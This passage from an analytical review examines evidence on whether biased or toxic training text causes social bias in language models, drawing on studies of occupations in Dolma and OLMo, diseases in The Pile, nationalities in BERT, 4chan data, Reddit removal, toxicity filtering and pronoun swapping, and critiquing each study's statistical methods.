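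If instead the templates produced much of BERT's score, they may also affect the scores of the other masked models, because Elsafoury and Hartmann used the same templates for all of them. There is good reason to suspect the templates. ALBERT, which Elsafoury and Hartmann say learned from the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, scored 0.42 on the American sentences, which would count as a preference for non-toxic ones. In the 2023 study, which used other templates and other groups, no two corresponding scores for BERT and ALBERT differed by more than 0.1. The design and wording of a test can evidently change the score by as much as anyone has attributed to the corpus.

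Social media may still be harmful as training text. The elevated score for women in the embedding trained on 4chan and 8chan is hard to dismiss, even with the rescaling, and HONEST also offers some support. Nozza and colleagues tested several versions of CamemBERT, a French model. For the version trained on Wikipedia, 4.2% of completions were hurtful, compared with 5.4% to 7.1% for the versions trained on web text. When they counted only the most likely completion, the figures were 7.6% for Wikipedia and 13% to 19% for web text. UmBERTo, an Italian model, showed the same pattern with 20 completions (5.1% for Wikipedia, 7.1% for web text) but not with one.

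Nozza and colleagues concluded that training data made no systematic difference. That seems right across all the languages but a little too cautious for French, where every version trained on web text scored higher than the Wikipedia version. However, these scores combine sentences about men and women, so they suggest that web text makes a model more abusive in general but don't show whether it makes the model more abusive towards one group than another.

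## Comparing the world, the corpus and the output

For some subjects, such as jobs and diseases, official statistics exist, and researchers can check both the training text and the model's output against them. Let $w$ be a group's share in the world, for example the percentage of electricians who are women. Let $c$ be the group's share in the corpus and $m$ its share in the text that the model writes. The model's total departure from reality then splits into two parts:

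$$m - w = (c - w) + (m - c).$$

The difference $c - w$ is the divergence between data and reality that Lopez's definition requires, and $m - c$ is what the model adds or removes. If $w$ is unequal, a corpus with $c = w$ can have only societal data bias. The calculation assumes that the corpus should depict the workforce or the patient population, which is one of several possible standards. It also doesn't show that structural inequality caused the divergence.

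### Women in construction

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, measured $c$ and $m$ for 220 occupations. They searched Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo model, for sentences containing both a job title and a gendered word such as "she" or "his". They then had the model write about people in the same jobs. Their results for construction and extraction jobs can be combined with an employment figure to give a rough decomposition.

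The score for this sector in Dolma is 0.37, the distance from an even split between men and women. Because men predominate, women had about 50 − 37 = 13% of the gendered mentions. In the base model's output, women's share was 7.3 percentage points lower, or about 6%. According to *Women in Construction QF 2025* (2025), a fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, women held 4.3% of these jobs in the United States in 2024.

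| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Women's share of workers ($w$) | 4.3% |
| Women's share in the corpus ($c$) | 13% |
| Women's share in the base model's output ($m$) | 5.7% |
| Divergence of the data ($c - w$) | +8.7 points |
| Change made by the model ($m - c$) | −7.3 points |
| Total departure from reality ($m - w$) | +1.4 points |

The corpus overstates women's share of the workforce, but the model nearly cancels this error, so its output looks almost accurate when compared only with the labour market. Most of the gender imbalance in the output is societal, since the workforce is over 95% male.

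However, the 13% may be partly a counting error. "The electrician told her that the wiring was unsafe" contains a job title and a female word, but the woman is the customer. If the gendered word referred to somebody other than the worker in 19% of the gendered sentences, and half of those people were women, a true share of 4.3% would show up as 13%. The model's output probably has fewer such errors, because a pronoun that follows a prompt like "The electrician is" is likely to refer to the electrician. Some of the apparent change between corpus and output could therefore come from the counting method.

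### 220 occupations in Dolma and OLMo

For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents. They also generated texts with three versions of OLMo 7B, using 23 prompts and four decoding settings, with 50 texts per model for every combination. That makes about 3 million texts, although the paper gives a total of over 16 million. They discarded texts with no gendered words or with words of both genders.

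Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women were generally underrepresented compared with American labour statistics, though construction seems to be an exception.

Thaler and colleagues describe the correlation between women's share of each occupation in the corpus and in the base model's output as strong for all prompt types and decoding settings. A strong correlation means that the occupations keep roughly the same order, but the shares can still differ. If women's shares in three jobs were 20%, 40% and 60% in the corpus and 11%, 31% and 51% in the output, the correlation would be perfect even though each share was nine percentage points lower in the output.

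The amplification score measures this kind of shift by subtracting women's share in the corpus from their share in the output. A positive score therefore means that women make up a larger share of the output than of the corpus, and a negative score means a smaller share. The sign is easy to misread because Thaler and colleagues define positive values as amplification of bias.

The base model's average score was −8.52 percentage points. Most occupations already leaned male in the corpus, so this reduction made the imbalance worse, and Thaler and colleagues are right that the base model amplified the bias. The average distance from an even split grew from 25 points in Dolma to 35 in the model's output.

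Prompt type and decoding together explained less than 3% of the variation in gender shares for each model. All four settings used sampling, so this result is consistent with the large effects of beam search in translation.

### The instruction-tuned versions

The other two versions of OLMo went through post-training. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version learned from sample instructions and answers, and the Instruct version also learned from preferences between answers. For several sectors, the table gives women's approximate share in Dolma and the difference, in percentage points, between that share and the share in each model's output.

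| Sector | Dolma | Base | SFT | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and extraction | 13% | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Life and social science | 26% | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 29% | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Average of all sectors or occupations | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

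The Instruct version wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. Its average distance from an even split was 25 points, the same as Dolma's, but mostly in the other direction. Post-training therefore removed the bias only if "bias" means too few women. Measured by distance from an even split, the Instruct version was about as biased as the corpus. It still wrote about women far less often in manual jobs than in science, so the order of the occupations still reflected the old stereotypes, although the correlation with Dolma fell to "moderate to low".

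For the two tuned versions, $m - c$ does not isolate what the model did with its data, because they also learned from instruction data that Thaler and colleagues did not analyse. The prompts also differed, since the base model completed sentences while the tuned versions answered requests, such as to describe a suitable candidate for a job.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, partly filled this gap with a newer model, OLMo 3. In its fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations they studied appeared mainly with men. Yet fine-tuning multiplied the odds that the model would write about a woman by 2.31, which would raise a share of 50% to 70%. For these jobs, the output moved away from the proportions in the fine-tuning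 data, so simple counts of gendered words evidently can't explain the change.

For nearly all of 84 occupations, Gadhia and colleagues' base model wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would predict, whereas Thaler and colleagues' base model, OLMo 7B, underrepresented women. The pretraining corpora may have differed, but the prompts and the method of identifying gender also did. Gadhia and colleagues used a language model to infer the person's gender from each story, and it was right for 90.5% of the stories in which the prompt had specified one. It would be unwise to assume from OLMo 7B alone that base models in general underrepresent women.

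### Diseases and demographic groups

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) applied a similar design to medicine. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, usually within 250 tokens. They also used language models to score sentences built from templates such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by average score. Comparable American figures on real prevalence existed for 15 of the diseases.

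Diabetes shows how far apart the rankings can be. (Llama 3 did not learn from The Pile alone.)

| Group | Mentions near "diabetes" in The Pile | Real cases per 10,000 people | Rank in Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 2 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 3 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 5 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 4 |

White people rank first in the corpus and Indigenous people last, the reverse of their real-world ranks. White was the most frequent racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases, and men were the most frequent gender for 59.

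But the table compares raw counts with rates, and a large group can have more patients even if each member is less likely to be ill. If, for illustration, the United States had 60 white people for every Indigenous person, the rates above would give about 22 white diabetics for each Indigenous one. The Pile has only ten white mentions for each Indigenous mention, so by this standard it would overrepresent Indigenous patients. Keyword matching also inflates some counts, because "white" also matches "white blood cells". Chen and colleagues tried to separate such uses automatically but lacked the computing power for a corpus of this size.

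Comparing ratios across diseases is one way to avoid the problem of group size. If the corpus reflected actual prevalence, the ratio of Black to white mentions should be highest for diseases that are relatively more common among Black people. For the 13 diseases with more than a few hundred mentions, the rank correlation between the ratio of mentions and the ratio of prevalence, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.1. This estimate is rough because it covers so few diseases, but it supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the corpus is a poor guide to who gets ill.

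They then compared the rankings in the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of groups, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero for models of every size. The models' rankings were usually closer to The Pile's, especially on gender.

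This is some evidence that the corpus affects the models' output more than the facts do, but the models' rankings matched the corpus only loosely. The racial group they ranked first was often not the one The Pile mentioned most. They ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while in The Pile Indigenous people held that place for 86 of the 89 diseases. On gender, larger models generally followed the corpus less closely than smaller ones did.

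The templates may explain part of the mismatch. Llama 3 ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women above men for all 15 diseases, from heart attacks to deafness. Because the ranking hardly changes with the disease, it probably reflects how readily the model continues "patients are usually" with each group's name. Subtracting the score each name gets when no disease is mentioned would better test what the model has learned about illness.

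### Nationalities in BERT's corpus

In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) studied 30 nationalities and broader groups such as "Arab" and "Asian". They collected every sentence in BERT's pretraining data that named one of them, hid the name, and used a sentiment classifier to rate the rest. The average rating shows how positive the surrounding text was.

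To measure bias in BERT itself, they trained a small classifier to predict positive or negative sentiment from BERT's internal representations of sentences that mentioned no nationality. They then tested it on neutral sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral" and recorded how much the nationality shifted the predicted sentiment.

The correlation between corpus and model was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. It would still be about 0.48 without the two most extreme scores in BERT, the lowest for Turks and the highest for Brazilians. There were clear exceptions. Text about Vietnamese people, for example, was among the most negative, but BERT's score for them was close to neutral.

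Köksal and colleagues say that the result strongly suggests a causal relationship. Their comparison of languages adds some support. In a Turkish model, "Turkish" raised the sentiment of a neutral sentence and "Greek" lowered it, while a Dutch model did the opposite. A quirk of the method would be unlikely to produce opposite effects in the two models. But the models differ in vocabulary and training procedure as well as corpus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

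This design has no $w$, because no statistic measures how positively people ought to write about Syrians. The most negative text was about nationalities associated with war, including Syrians, Vietnamese, Israelis and Afghans. Much of that text may be accurate history, and over 90% of the sentences came from Wikipedia. The study therefore links negative text to negative associations without showing that the text was hateful or false. Its findings also make it more plausible that BERT learned some of its unfavourable associations from edited articles about conflict.

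Nationalities whose members write a lot of English text, such as Americans and Indians, tended to appear in more positive sentences. Köksal and colleagues suggest that these writers improve how the corpus depicts their own group. Grieve and colleagues expect more representative sampling to have the same effect. Köksal and colleagues' explanation remains a conjecture, because their study did not compare what insiders and outsiders wrote about the same nationality.

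### Race, caste and religion without a corpus

Several newer studies cover groups other than women, but they compare output only with the world. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models invent workers in 41 occupations and compared their race and gender with American labour statistics. It measured racial variety within each occupation by entropy, which is zero if everyone belongs to one group and two bits if four groups are equally common. The real average was about 1.3 bits, equivalent to roughly 2.5 equally common groups. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged between 0.62 and 0.83 bits, equivalent to fewer than two groups, while Gemini came close to the real figure. Fewer than 1% of the invented workers were multiracial.

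The contrast with Gemini suggests that training on web text need not lead to a lack of variety. But without $c$, nobody can tell whether the other three models learned a distorted picture from their corpora or narrowed an accurate one when they generated text, as greedy search would.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared the caste and religion of characters in stories about Indian rituals with census figures. Some gaps were large, ranging from 23 percentage points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Prompts that asked for diversity did not consistently narrow the gaps, and in Rajasthan and Odisha they sometimes left the General castes, who are outside India's official categories of disadvantage, underrepresented. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found mixed departures from the religious make-up of the United States. All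 four models it tested mostly described people as Christian or unaffiliated.

### Choosing the figures for the world

The value of $w$ depends on the country and the year. Thaler and colleagues chose American statistics because Dolma is over 98% English and draws heavily on Western sources. This choice is reasonable, but the corpus also contains text from Britain, India and elsewhere, so part of any gap between $c$ and $w$ could come from comparing that text with American statistics.

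The choice of country for the baseline may matter little for some purposes. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images of about 75 professions with labour data. The share of men in the images correlated at 0.87 with American figures and 0.89 with global ones, apparently because professions rank similarly by gender in both sets of figures. Correlations this close can't show which country a model depicts, and the size of $c - w$ may still change a lot with the baseline.

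The comparison also depends on the dates of the data. According to IWPR, women made up 1.8% of American carpenters in 2015 and 4.2% in 2024. A web corpus includes novels, obituaries and histories from much earlier, so it can show a smaller share of women than today's while accurately describing the periods its texts come from. This gap counts as a divergence only if the corpus should depict the present.

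### Errors in counting the corpus

Selection could distort Thaler and colleagues' counts much more than random error, for instance if the search tool favoured pages that repeat a job title many times, such as job advertisements. With 100,000 independent mentions, random error in a share of 13% would be only about 0.1 percentage points. Job titles can also be ambiguous. The list includes "model", "judge" and "captain", and on the web "model" often means a product.

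Generic "he" causes a different error. "A doctor should wash his hands" is counted as a mention of a man, although it is about doctors in general. Older and more formal writing often uses this construction, which lowers women's measured share in the corpus even if writers describe individual women in the right proportion. The convention is arguably a product of inequality too, but it is a different problem from having too few stories about female doctors, and adding more of those stories would reduce its effect without removing it.

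The comparison excludes texts that avoid gendered words or use "they". If a tuned model uses "they" for most doctors and "she" for a few, its measured share of women could be 100%. Publishing the share of texts excluded for each model would help readers judge how much this affects the results.

### A shared cause behind corpus and output

Most electricians are men, and almost any large body of English text will reflect this. As with Yahia and colleagues' stereotype scores, OLMo's output might therefore match another web corpus about as well as its own training corpus. The model could also have learned the pattern from first names, photo captions or pages about trade unions instead of the sentences the researchers counted.

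A more demanding test would use the occupations where the corpus departs from the labour market. For each occupation $o$, one could fit

$$m_o = \alpha + \beta c_o + \gamma w_o.$$

Suppose women make up 40% of each of two occupations in reality, but 20% of one and 35% of the other in the corpus. If the model's output also has a smaller share of women in the first, it is following the text, since the real shares are equal. A large $\beta$ would show this pattern across all the occupations. Thaler and colleagues already have $w$, $c$ and $m$ for 220 occupations, so the test would need no new data. Errors in counting $c$ would tend to make $\beta$ look too small, and a large value could still reflect some other feature of the same text. Ruling that out would require changing the sentences and retraining the model.

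## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the effects of whatever accompanies it by changing the text, keeping the rest of the training the same and comparing the resulting models. Pretraining is expensive, so they usually do this with models far smaller than the ones people use.

Yahia and colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of models that differ in their pretraining text, for the broadest such comparison. They tested 25 of these models, each with about a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, and all with the same design and training settings. The measures were again CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, on which a model with no preference for stereotypes would score 50%.

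### Dolma without Reddit

One of the 25 models was trained on Dolma and another on Dolma without its Reddit text. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so more text from the rest of Dolma replaced the Reddit text.

| Models | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| All 25 data recipes, lowest to highest | 52.0–59.8% | 59.4–63.7% |
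| One recipe, ten random seeds, lowest to highest | 48.8–52.8% | 56.6–59.5% |

Removing Reddit left both overall scores almost unchanged. On CrowS-Pairs the difference amounts to two sentence pairs out of 1,677.

The 95% margins of error, about 2.4 points for CrowS-Pairs and 2.1 for StereoSet, cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of sentences. Retraining the same model on the same text can also change its score, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. Yahia and colleagues measured this variation using ten copies of Pythia 410M, a smaller model, that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation was 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, so two copies would differ by more than about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs, or 2.3 on StereoSet, only one time in 20. The effect of removing Reddit is far smaller than these differences.

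If the DataDecide models vary as much between seeds, chance could account for roughly half of the variance among the 25 recipes. This is a rough guess because the two sets of models differ in size and corpus. Chance could also explain the odd result that a mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus alone.

Scores for single types of bias are even less stable. The CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance, which is based on about 70 pairs, ranged from 46% to 65% across the ten seeds. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks and moved the race scores in opposite directions. I would not conclude much from either change based on one training run.

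At least one recipe had an effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs, while one trained on only the 3% of it that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated most educational scored 52.0%, the lowest of the 25 recipes. On StereoSet the drop was two points, which is within the usual variation between seeds, and a model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself scored a typical 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. So the choice of text can matter, but its effect is hard to predict. FineWeb-Edu also contains almost no African American Language, a gap that neither benchmark measures.

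### Why the Reddit result says little about hate

The comparison is decent evidence that Reddit was not the main source of the stereotypes in these models. It is much weaker evidence about hate speech, because the benchmarks mostly test stereotypes like that of the lazy Italian. A model could become much more likely to insult refugees without its score changing.

Dolma's developers may also have already filtered the Reddit text for toxicity, in which case the experiment mostly removed ordinary conversation. The rest of Dolma includes a web crawl, which can contain forums and comment pages that express the same attitudes. A model with a billion parameters may respond to its data differently from a much larger one.

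Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, leaving out one kind of source at a time. They then gave each model prompts that named a gender, racial or religious group, and counted how often the toxicity classifier Perspective rated the continuation as toxic. The rate was 4.6% with the whole corpus and 4.7% without the sources labelled "social". But those sources made up only 1.2% of the data and included European Parliament proceedings, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of hateful posts.

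Leaving out books lowered the rate to 4.0%, though the margins of error (0.7 to 0.8 points) overlap. Books were the most profane and toxic part of the Pile according to the same classifier. This may help explain why BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, had a high score for offensive associations. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) built a close copy of BERT's corpus, and their classifiers labelled 0.95% of its sentences as toxic and 0.34% as hateful. Some of those labels are surely mistakes, but edited text evidently contains some abuse.

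### Fine-tuning on partisan tweets

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a much smaller collection of text, takes less computation than pretraining a new model to test the effect of social media. But it tests pretraining less directly, because the new text comes last and is not mixed with other text, whereas in pretraining the same posts would be a small part of a huge mixture.

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. Before and after fine-tuning, they had each model write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Their statistical comparison controlled for sentence length and variety of words.

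The odds that a sentence was negative were 1.8 times as high for "they" as for "we" before fine-tuning, and 6.5 times as high afterwards. If 20% of the "we" sentences were negative, these ratios would mean that 31% of the "they" sentences were negative before and 62% after. The odds that a sentence was positive were 1.9 times as high for "we" as for "they" before fine-tuning, and 4.6 times as high afterwards. Both gaps grew in every model, including the BLOOMZ models, which had shown no significant hostility towards "they" before fine-tuning.

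Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on seven versions of the tweet data, with all, half or none of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both. Removing half of either kind made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias further, and removing all of both brought it back to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below.

This is strong evidence that a model can pick up hostility from particular sentences in its training text. The evidence would be stronger if one of the seven versions had removed the same number of other sentences, because less fine-tuning of any sort should leave the model closer to where it began. "They" in these tweets often means the other major party, as in the generated sentence about "the evil Democrats", so the experiment supports the mechanism that Elsafoury and Hartmann describe but does not test it on marginalized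 groups.

### Six online communities

In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on posts and replies from each of six online communities. Two of these discussed shares or cryptocurrency, and two discussed COVID-19, including NoNewNormal, a since-banned subreddit that opposed pandemic measures. The others were a Muslim forum, Ummah, and a Christian one, ChristianChat. Each collection had between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples.

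Every model then answered each of the same 266 prompts 50 times. A typical prompt was "What is your opinion on" followed by the name of a group. A program called VADER rated the sentiment of each answer from −1 to 1. The gaps below are the average for a marginalized group minus the average for a dominant one, so a negative number means the marginalized group fared worse.

| Model | Black − white | Muslim − Christian | Jewish − Christian | Homosexual − heterosexual |
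| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo, no fine-tuning | −0.070 | −0.130 | −0.064 | −0.084 |
| Cryptocurrency | +0.013 | −0.038 | +0.031 | +0.009 |
| WallStreetBets | −0.026 | −0.007 | +0.137 | −0.026 |
| COVID | −0.031 | −0.025 | −0.027 | −0.043 |
| NoNewNormal | −0.067 | −0.137 | −0.147 | −0.054 |
| Ummah | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.033 | −0.049 |
| ChristianChat | +0.001 | −0.236 | −0.091 | −0.058 |

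Social-media text mostly made the models more negative about everybody. In the COVID model, for example, average sentiment fell from 0.15 to −0.11 for Black people and from 0.22 to −0.08 for white people. In 20 of the 24 comparisons with the original model, the marginalized group's disadvantage shrank or reversed. Some of the generated answers are vile, though, and Wald and Pfahler stress how readily the models absorbed bias.

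The exceptions make sense given the communities. Training on ChristianChat nearly doubled the gap between Muslims and Christians. Training on NoNewNormal more than doubled the gap between Jews and Christians, which Wald and Pfahler tentatively connect with antisemitic conspiracy theories. Text from a particular community can apparently make a model more biased against a particular group, which is closer to the effect the theory predicts than a general rise in abuse would be.

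The Muslim forum is also a small test of whether text by members of a group improves how a model depicts them. The result does not show that the writers' identity made a difference. The gap between Muslims and Christians narrowed from 0.13 to 0.03, but it narrowed about as much in the cryptocurrency and COVID models, and the average sentiment about Muslims fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14.

These numbers are rough. Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned one model per community, so nobody knows how much the gaps would vary between runs. VADER rates words rather than attitudes, so a conversation about a disease will sound negative whoever is in it. Wald and Pfahler also warn that some group names alone affect the classifiers' scores. "Poor" counts as negative, and their toxicity classifier rates "gay" as severely toxic. Because the prompts were identical, comparing each model with the original GPT-Neo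 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### 4chan in the pretraining corpus

The most direct evidence about abusive posts in pretraining data comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on C4 plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model would do worse because it had seen less ordinary text, and trained each version twice with different seeds.

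The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, and Perspective rated the continuations from 0 to 100 for toxicity. Toxigen contains harmless statements and toxic ones aimed at 13 groups, such as ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. Real Toxicity Prompts contains openings chosen because they tend to draw out toxic text of any kind. When 4chan made up 10% of the training data, the average score rose from 41 to 50 on Toxigen and from 31 to 46 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

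Abusive text in pretraining therefore makes a base model more abusive. Two results limit what we can conclude about marginalized groups. The model trained without 4chan data already scored 41 on Toxigen, perhaps because C4 isn't as clean as Li and colleagues assume, or because any competent model continues a toxic statement with more toxic text. Toxicity also rose more on the general prompts than on the ones about groups. Li and colleagues don't compare minorities with dominant groups, so the experiment can't show whether 4chan data widened the gap between them.

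The experiment also lacks a version with the same amount of harmless forum chat. 4chan posts are more hateful than web pages, but they also differ in slang, length and tone, so some of the rise could come from the model learning to write like a forum user.

### Why toxic data can make correction easier

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to see how several methods of reducing toxicity affected the clean model and the model whose training data was 10% 4chan. Lower scores are better.

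| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
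| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model that started out more toxic ended up less toxic than the other model under every method. The difference was smallest with fine-tuning on sample answers and among the largest with steering.

A model represents a passage as long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. Steering pushes the numbers away from that direction while the model writes. The difficulty is that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Let $v_i$ be the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

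$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If toxicity overlaps with medical vocabulary by 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from medical vocabulary, and it starts to write badly. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push moves it only 3 units away from medical vocabulary, so developers can push harder before the writing gets worse.

In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, but less so as it became more common in the training data. They argue that toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, so its representation in the model overlaps with those of other concepts, which makes it hard to isolate later.

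The evidence for OLMo itself is less direct. When the model had been trained with 25% 4chan data, simple classifiers using its internal activations recognized toxic statements about one percentage point more accurately on average. A few parts of the model improved more, and steering acts on the 30 most accurate parts. These results fit the explanation, but better recognition is not the same as less overlap, which was measured only in the tiny model.

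Correction also makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. The strongly steered 4chan model scored 2.6 on Toxigen, but its average penalty on ordinary web text was 3.23, compared with 2.60 for the clean model. Weak steering gave a better balance. It brought the 4chan model to 16.3 on Toxigen with a penalty of 2.65, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, with a penalty of 2.88.

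The 10% figure deserves some caution because Li and colleagues chose it for its results on these same tests. When the share of 4chan data rose above 10%, toxicity under steering began to rise again. The benefit also depends on someone correcting the model. Anyone who releases or uses the base model without that correction gets more abusive output and no benefit.

### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of removing toxic text, the more obvious remedy. They trained models on C4, without its usual word-list filter, after removing every document that Perspective scored above a set toxicity threshold. The table shows how often the models produced toxic text after prompts that name a group, and the change in how well they recognized toxic text after training for that task.

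| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic continuations | Recognition of toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 3.9% | – |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | 3.1% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | 2.4% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | 1.8% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | 1.2% | −5.2% |
| Any word on C4's list | 78.6% | 2.3% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | 4.8% | +1.4% |

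The steady decline is hard to attribute to chance, even though Longpre and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per filter. Filtering can in principle raise the rate of abuse for a group if it removes too many harmless mentions of that group. Here the average rate across groups fell, even with the crude word list, though it could still have risen for an individual group.

However, the same classifier, Perspective, chose the documents and graded the output, so the results probably overstate how well the filters work. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, the filter removes them, the model writes fewer of them, and its score improves even though no harmful text was removed. The word list is a partial check because it doesn't use Perspective, and it worked nearly as well as a classifier that removed a similar amount of text.

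The last column matters because people also use language models to find hate speech. A model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognizing it, and a weaker moderation tool would leave the targets of abuse less protected. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers favour recognition during pretraining and suppress toxic output afterwards. The 4chan results support that advice, at least for developers who take the second step.

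When Longpre and colleagues filtered for quality instead, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to between 3.8% and 4.3%, depending on the threshold. This increase may not be real, because the error margins overlap and the model trained on unfiltered C4 scored 3.4% in these results but 3.9% in the toxicity-filter results. Still, it is fairly clear that quality filtering did not reduce toxic output. This also counters the objection that toxicity filters work only by shrinking the corpus, since removing about a quarter of the documents for low quality brought no drop like the one from 3.9% to 1.8% under toxicity filtering.

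Yahia and colleagues likewise found no consistent effect of quality filtering on stereotypes. Keeping the top 10% of documents according to one classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Only the larger change exceeds the usual difference between two random seeds.

### Deleting or rewriting toxic sentences

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether models learn stereotypes from toxic text, or only abuse. They used "BabyLMs", models similar to BERT that learn from about 100 million words. Training one took around 30 hours on a graphics processor instead of more than 500, so they could run comparisons that earlier researchers had skipped. They measured bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

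Classifiers labelled about 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences clearly lowered the bias score and slightly reduced the model's performance on grammar and basic facts. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance by the same amount but lowered bias less, so the reduction in bias came from removing toxic sentences rather than from shrinking the corpus.

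This is the best evidence so far that toxic text contributes to stereotypes in general. It can be reconciled with the Reddit result if stereotypes depend on toxic sentences from any source, because removing Reddit leaves those in the rest of the corpus. But toxic sentences probably name women, Muslims or gay people more often than random sentences do, so deleting them removes mentions of these groups as well as abuse. A better control would delete harmless sentences that name the same groups equally often.

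Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite the toxic sentences politely while preserving their meaning. Bias fell surprisingly little. They suspect that Llama introduced its own biases into the corpus. A simpler possibility is that a polite version of an insult still contains the stereotype. For example, "Women are too emotional to lead" would pass most toxicity filters. If this explanation is right, making the wording polite reduces bias much less than removing the stereotyped claims, and toxicity scores are a poor way to identify the sentences from which models learn stereotypes.

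### Swapping "he" for "she"

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) changed only pronouns in the training data, whereas deleting text changes many things at once. They repeated the last 7% of pretraining for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the same documents in the same order but replacing all masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%.

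One test, adapted from a benchmark called WinoBias, gives the model a sentence in which a mover asks a librarian about some books, and then asks whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype. This share fell at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The gender score on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, while language skill declined only slightly.

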